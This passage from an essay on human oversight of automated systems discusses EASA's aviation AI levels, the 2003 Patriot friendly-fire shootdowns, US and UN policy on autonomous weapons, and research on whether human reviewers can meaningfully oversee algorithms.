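| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

A cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial is an example of level 1. It helps crews compare options while "the pilot remains the decision-maker", as the company puts it in AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. An automatic collision-avoidance manoeuvre built with AI would probably belong at level 2, because the pilots can disconnect it. An AI version of the system that landed the King Air in Colorado would be closer to level 3.

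Like other single scales, these levels group together systems that leave the human different amounts of control. Level 1 covers both a display that highlights traffic and one that shows an instruction to climb, although the second makes part of the pilot's choice. Level 2 does not separate a machine that waits for consent from one that acts first. EASA partly makes up for this by asking more specific questions, including whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

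EASA proposed its first detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2 and respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which aviation rules must take into account. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular fields of aviation, and the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* mention aerodromes as a possible addition.

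Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on operations in which the human is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. The guidance is not yet law, and the rules for airlines and manufacturers could still change.

EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is sensible if the verification is independent, as when an engineer recalculates a result by another method. An engineer who only reads the tool's answer and finds it plausible has not verified it independently. If a regulator accepted that kind of review, a weak human check would become a reason to demand less evidence about the software.

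### Weapons that fire without approval

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, even though the case for ruling out automatic action is strongest for weapons. A weapon's error can kill many people at once, the target cannot appeal, and an enemy has good reason to deceive the sensors. But some weapons have to fire within seconds. The American Patriot missile system illustrates both the danger of automatic action and the need for speed.

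Patriot batteries track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and can fire with or without an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on reacting quickly and had covered little about recognising false alarms.

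A human therefore approved the first shot. In the second case, on 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. The batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, and the board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made 3 million such observations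 and misclassified one in a million, they would have produced three false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

More human control would probably have prevented the second shootdown, since nobody had decided to fire. It would not have been enough to prevent the first, because the crew already had the authority to refuse. They needed a source of information independent of the radar track, such as a working link to other units.

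### What American policy allows

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon.

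The directive requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

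Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need this senior review if they fire only at objects, not people. The exemption covers guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles, which could fire too late if they had to wait for approval. But a radar return classified as an object can be an aircraft with people in it, as in both Patriot cases, so the safety of the exemption depends on correct classification.

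### Error, dignity and accountability

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the machines will make errors a person would avoid. Software may recognise a rifle but not that the person holding it is surrendering, or is a farmer protecting sheep. Every copy of the weapon can also repeat the same mistake before anyone notices.

The dignity argument applies even to a machine that kills only lawful targets. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill a person should come from someone who can deliberate about it. On this view, leaving the decision to a machine treats people as objects to be sorted.

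The best-known argument about accountability comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody whom a court can fairly hold responsible. The programmer may not have foreseen the act, the commander may not have controlled the weapon, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

Defenders of such weapons reply that people also make terrible errors. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew, under pressure, reported that it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine could do better in some situations, because it feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself.

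They also have an answer on accountability, since a commander can be responsible for releasing a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit. Courts could judge whether the commander knew the weapon's limits and took proper care. This works well for recklessness, but it doesn't resolve Sparrow's case, in which the commander was careful and the error was unforeseeable. On dignity, they can point out that an artillery crew often knows nothing about the people its shells will kill. This weakens the claim that automatic killing is uniquely wrong, although someone could reply that the crew still chose the target.

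The strength of these arguments depends on the weapon. The dignity argument does not apply to destroying an unmanned missile, and the delay from waiting for a human decision matters much more there than in most attacks on people. When a weapon attacks a person, the error, dignity and accountability arguments all apply. The case for banning automatic action is therefore strongest for weapons that select people as targets. For missile defence, the arguments support narrower limits, such as allowing automatic fire only while a missile attack is likely and the airspace is clear of friendly aircraft.

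A human decision can also become a formality. In an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify people as targets and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person made a decision about every target but used very little of the judgement that opponents of autonomous weapons want to preserve.

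### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty. A group of government experts has worked on a draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest through "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

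The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The General Assembly can act by majority, and in November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution calling for progress on an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against it. A treaty without the main military powers would not bind the countries most able to build such weapons.

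Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed more specific rules. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and limit the targets, duration and area of use for the rest. This fits the arguments better than applying the same rule to an anti-missile gun and a drone that targets soldiers.

### Can people do what the policies ask?

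Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggested they could not.

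His second argument is that a promise of human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency adopts software it would otherwise have had to reject. Wilson and colleagues call a similar practice in marketing and commentary "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They suggest asking what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for that effect.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it. Under this proposal, Detroit police would have had to test whether detectives and witnesses reject false face recognition matches before relying on them to do so.

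People can sometimes oversee algorithms well. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its performance. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found encouraging evidence from real work at a child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could read the allegations and consult other records, so they had a way to notice that a score did not fit the case.

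This supports Green's demand for evidence more than his general pessimism. The hotline staff and the Detroit detectives both had the authority to disregard the software, but only a test could have shown beforehand which group would use that authority well.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another problem with nominal oversight in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on the operators.

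The Tempe crash partly fits her account. Prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, but the operator had failed to watch the road, and the NTSB also criticised Uber. After Porcha Woodruff's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the software. The work was poor, but he did not explain why the department had expected a line-up to correct a false match.

Elish's case studies show why an organisation may prefer oversight that does not work, since an overseer who catches few errors can still take the blame. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger as responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Case studies cannot show how often blame is misplaced.

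### Conditions for oversight that works

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) builds on four conditions for human oversight from Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene (causal power), know enough to recognise a risk (epistemic access), be in a fit state to act (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Article 14 deals mostly with the first two, but an exhausted controller may meet those and still fail the third.

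Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having an overseer is not enough. Oversight can succeed when a person takes over from a failing AI, catches its errors, or works with it to do better than either could alone. They name three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. Researchers have tested parts of each precondition, mostly in studies of people working with machines rather than of formal oversight.

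| Precondition | The question it raises | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the overseer have the right information? | Clinical histories improved radiologists' diagnoses |
| Information detection | Does the overseer notice it? | People with other tasks missed most failures of a consistent machine |
| Information interpretation | Does the overseer understand it? | Explanations of AI answers helped very little on average |
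| Oversight capability | Does the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act? | Doctors found fewer growths unaided after AI arrived, in an uncontrolled study |
| Intervention feasibility | Is there an action that works in the time available? | Many studies timed drivers' takeovers, but few used real cars |

These results support including each of the five preconditions, but they do not show that an organisation that meets all five will have effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues did not test that either. They turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that the template clarified responsibilities and exposed gaps, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors.

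In the hiring case, the template revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The AI Act's two-person rule for verifying face matches could create the same risk, so a deployer should at least have the two verifiers record their judgements before seeing each other's.

Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which small groups of specialists in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted clearer responsibilities, more insight into the AI's decisions, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other overseers. The researchers used these findings to derive twelve considerations for designing an oversight interface.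 Their account of what would motivate overseers is plausible, but they did not compare designs to see which helped people catch more errors.

Besides real-time oversight by the person at the screen, the framework of Gaube and colleagues also includes a systemic layer, in which developers look for patterns across many cases, and a compliance layer, in which officials enforce the rules. This partly answers Green, because a hospital can discover from a month of records that its software fails on one group of patients even if no radiologist noticed. But such a review comes too late for the patients whose scans were already misread, or for the pilot of an aircraft that a battery has already fired on.

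Organisations can test their human reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into the work, as a hospital could with old scans. Airport security services already do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A police force could insert known false matches among the real ones and record how many its examiners reject. These tests may overstate performance, because screeners who expect frequent fake weapons may be more alert than they would be for a real one that comes once in a career. Even so, a force whose examiners accepted most of the false matches would know before anyone was arrested that its human check was not working.
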